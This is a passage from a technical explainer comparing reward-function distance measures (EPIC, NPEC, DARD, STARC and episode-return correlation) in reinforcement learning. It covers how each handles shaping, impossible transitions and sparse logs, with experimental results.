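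The other combinations include jumps from cell 3 straight to the goal, which are impossible on any floor. Two rewards that differ only on such jumps also have a positive EPIC distance.

The NPEC baseline needs no canonicalisation. It searches for the reward equivalent to R_A that is nearest to R_B, then divides the remaining distance by the distance left when R_A is zero. It isn't symmetric in general, and in large tasks the search relies on gradient descent, which often fails to reach the nearest equivalent. In HalfCheetah and Hopper, the estimates often exceeded the theoretical maximum of 1.

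### DARD: keeping to possible moves

EPIC averages a reward function's outputs for many impossible moves into every canonical reward. This is reasonable for a hand-written reward function, which has a definite value everywhere, but a learned one has no training data for such moves, so its outputs are likely to be arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room.

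Their method, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), draws next states from a model of the environment instead. S′ is now a state that the agent could reach from s with a random action, and S″ is one that it could reach from s′:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

Shaping cancels as before. The average rewards for leaving s and s′ remove those states' potentials but introduce the average potentials of S′ and S″, which the last term removes. The distance is again the Pearson distance over sampled transitions.

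Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent has to reach a goal without touching the balls moving around it. In Reacher, a robot arm has to reach a target. They measured each reward's distance from the true one, trained a policy on it, and averaged the policies' true returns over five runs. The distances below use episodes with random actions:

| Reward function | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
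|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped copy | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Shaped copy, noise on impossible moves | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Regression, impossible moves in training | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

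The two regression models show where EPIC's error comes from. Both learned from the shaped reward and produced good policies. In Bouncing Balls, adding impossible moves to the training data lowered the EPIC distance from 0.690 to 0.014 but barely changed the policy's return. In Reacher, EPIC placed the preference model closer to the true reward than the ordinary regression model, even though the policy trained with the preference model had less than half the return.

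DARD ranks those two models correctly, but its distances give little idea of how much the difference matters. In Reacher, a distance of 0.050 went with a return of 82.3, and a distance of 0.064 with a return of 32.8. On expert episodes, the good regression model's DARD distance was 0.184, higher than the bad model's distance on random episodes. So DARD distances are useful for ranking rewards on one sample, but a threshold chosen on one sample would fail on another.

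DARD's main drawback is that it needs a transition model. Wulfe and colleagues also tested it with models learned from data, and most of the distances hardly changed. The exception was Reacher with expert episodes, where small errors in the predicted states lowered the regression model's distance from 0.184 to 0.143. A poor transition model could therefore make a bad reward look good. DARD also assumes that the transition rule will stay much the same, so it loses EPIC's ability to detect problems that would appear only after the rule changes, such as when a dry floor becomes wet.

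Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD works badly when every move available from a state has nearly the same reward, as happens in PointMaze. Comparing a move with its neighbours then removes most of the real reward and leaves the model's noise. This problem affects return correlation less because returns add up many small differences over an episode. Return correlation also avoids impossible moves without a transition model, as long as the episodes come from the real environment. But the start and the goal vary in Bouncing Balls, so shaping could still distort the correlation there.

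### STARC: measuring what the agent could lose

EPIC and DARD remove shaping but leave in chance rewards that average to zero. Suppose a task has two states, and a fair coin decides the next one whatever the agent does. Two reward functions, R_A and R_B, both give 100 if the state stays the same and −100 if it changes. R_A also gives 1 for the first of two actions, and R_B gives 1 for the second.

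The coin reward averages to zero, so the best policy for R_B always takes the action that is worthless under R_A and gets the lowest possible expected return under R_A. But both reward tables consist almost entirely of the same coin reward, so with uniform sampling their correlation is 0.99995, and the EPIC and ERC distances are both 0.005.

The EPIC regret bound still holds here, because it scales with ‖R_A‖₂, which is about 100. With K = 2, the bound is 16/(1 − γ), while the difference in return between the best and worst policies is only 1/(1 − γ). Skalse and colleagues object to the bound because people want to know how much reward they might lose compared with how much there is to gain, and ‖R_A‖₂ can be far greater than either.

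STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that removes chance rewards too. Each member works in three steps:

1. Canonicalise both rewards with a linear function that gives two rewards the same result exactly when they differ only by shaping and S′-redistribution.
2. Divide each result by its size under some norm.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

The simplest canonicalisation that Skalse and colleagues offer uses a fixed policy π, which can be any policy at all, including random actions. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s when the agent follows π. The canonical reward is

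c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s),

where S′ follows the true transition rule. This is how much better or worse it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start. Averaging over S′ removes the chance rewards, and V acts as a potential that removes the shaping.

In the dry corridor, let π be "always right", and let going left in cell 3 leave the robot where it is. With the reward for arriving, going left from cells 1, 2 and 3 gets −0.19, −0.171 and −0.081, and going right always gets 0. With the charge per move, every value is nine times as large, and step 2 removes this factor. On the wet floor, the adjustments for spinning that pushed ERC to 1 average to zero for each action, so they disappear and the STARC distance is 0. In the coin example, only the two opposite action rewards remain, and the distance is at its maximum.

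### Sound, complete and nearly unique

Skalse and colleagues judge a distance d by its soundness and completeness, which Skalse and Abate also use. Let W be the largest relative loss under R_A from moving to a policy that R_B ranks at least as high. Soundness means W is at most U · d for some constant U, and completeness means W is at least L · d for some positive constant L, with the same constants for all reward functions in the environment. Completeness also requires d to be 0 whenever all policies have the same expected return under R_A and all policies have the same expected return under R_B.

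Every STARC distance is sound and complete when there are finitely many states and actions. EPIC and ERC are neither sound nor complete. They aren't sound because, as the coin example shows, raising the coin reward can make the distance arbitrarily small while the loss remains total. They aren't complete because chance rewards can make the distance positive between two reward functions that rank all policies the same way.

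Skalse and colleagues also prove that any two sound and complete distances are within constant factors of each other. Leaving aside rewards that give every policy the same return, W is at least L₁d₁ because d₁ is complete, and at most U₂d₂ because d₂ is sound. So d₁ ≤ (U₂/L₁)d₂, and swapping the two distances gives a bound in the other direction.

They conclude that nobody should expect to improve on STARC substantially. That seems too strong for practical use, because constant factors can be large and matter a great deal when ranking learned rewards. Their own experiments show differences within the family. They generated random environments with 32 states and four actions, sampled 49,152 pairs of rewards, and measured how well 223 distances correlated with regret:

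| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC, L₂ norm | 0.856 |
| STARC, L₁ norm | 0.873 |

STARC improves moderately on EPIC. With the same norms for both, STARC's canonicalisation did better than EPIC's in 40 of 42 combinations. The choice of norm can matter even more than the canonicalisation, since replacing EPIC's L₂ norms with norms based on the largest single value lowered its correlation with regret to 0.052.

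Estimating STARC in a continuous task was harder. In Reacher, on a scale from 0 to 2, the estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped copy, 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The order is right, but the distance for the shaped copy should be 0. Skalse and colleagues think that noise in the estimates adds up instead of cancelling. Someone with only one learned reward could not tell from an estimate of 0.90 that it was equivalent to the true reward.

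STARC needs the transition rule, or a way to sample from it, and an estimate of V for each reward function. Its guarantees hold for one environment at a time, so checking a reward for use in another environment requires computing the distance with that environment's transition rule. EPIC instead gives a single distance that doesn't depend on the transition rule.

Skalse and colleagues also criticise DARD. Its last term depends on both s and s′ in a way that a potential-shaping term cannot, so the transformed reward may rank policies differently from the original, and applying the transformation twice may give a different result from applying it once. Wulfe and colleagues don't provide a regret bound either.

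DARD can still score impossible moves. Skalse and colleagues prove this with a loop of three states and two rewards that differ only on impossible moves. But their example compares moves between all pairs of states. If it sampled only possible moves, as Wulfe and colleagues do, every reward would be 0 and the distance would be undefined.

But the objection itself is sound. In the corridor, for a recorded move from cell 2 to cell 1, S′ can be cell 3 and S″ can be the goal, so DARD scores a jump from cell 3 to the goal. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge that this term is slightly unrealistic, but they found their learned rewards fairly insensitive to it.

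### Sparse records and episode totals

Canonicalisation becomes unreliable when the data covers few transitions and nobody can query the reward function on the rest. This happens with old logs that list the reward at each step but don't include the program that computed it. The obvious workaround is to replace the average reward for leaving a state with the average over the recorded moves from that state, but the potentials then no longer cancel. Write φ(s) for the average potential of the recorded next states after s. Apart from a constant, shaping leaves behind

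γ²φ(s′) − γφ(s).

In the full EPIC formula, φ is the same for every state, so it adds only a constant, which does not affect the correlation. But in recorded data, the next state depends on the current one.

Suppose γ = 0.9, the hint uses minus the distance to the goal, and the log contains only the three moves from cell 3 straight to the goal. The original reward becomes 0, 0.9 and 0 on those moves, and the shaped one becomes 0.99, 1.8 and 0. The distance between the two rewards is 0.29, although they are equivalent. Collecting more episodes from the same policy would not help, because they would contain the same three moves.

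Return correlation can't be computed from this log either, because it requires more than one distinct return. But it requires only varied episodes from the same start cell, not every possible move from each state. If some episodes include a step back, the returns vary, and the hint adds the same 3 to every return from cell 3, so the distance is exactly 0. STARC could also be computed from recorded steps, because its averages involve only next states that occur, but the log would have to show several actions in each state and contain enough data to estimate V.

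Unlike these transition-based methods, ERC works when only episode totals are available. It is also simpler to set up, since it requires no transition model, value estimate or choice of norm.

Episode totals also retain the effect of episode length. If a constant b is added to every reward, the four terms in EPIC's formula change by b, γb, −b and −γb. These changes cancel, so the distance between the original and shifted rewards is 0, as it is in DARD. But in a task that can end, adding a constant can change which policy is best. A transition-based method can detect this only if the data represents the end of the task as a state where both rewards are 0 from then on. That state is easy to leave out because recordings usually stop when the task ends.

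Computing both distances can therefore help diagnose a disagreement between reward functions. If the EPIC distance is near 0 and the ERC distance is large, the cause may be harmless shaping or a per-step constant that changes what the agent should do. For episodes that ran to their natural end, centring the returns by start state removes the effect of shaping. If the ERC distance is still large after that, episode length is the first thing to check.
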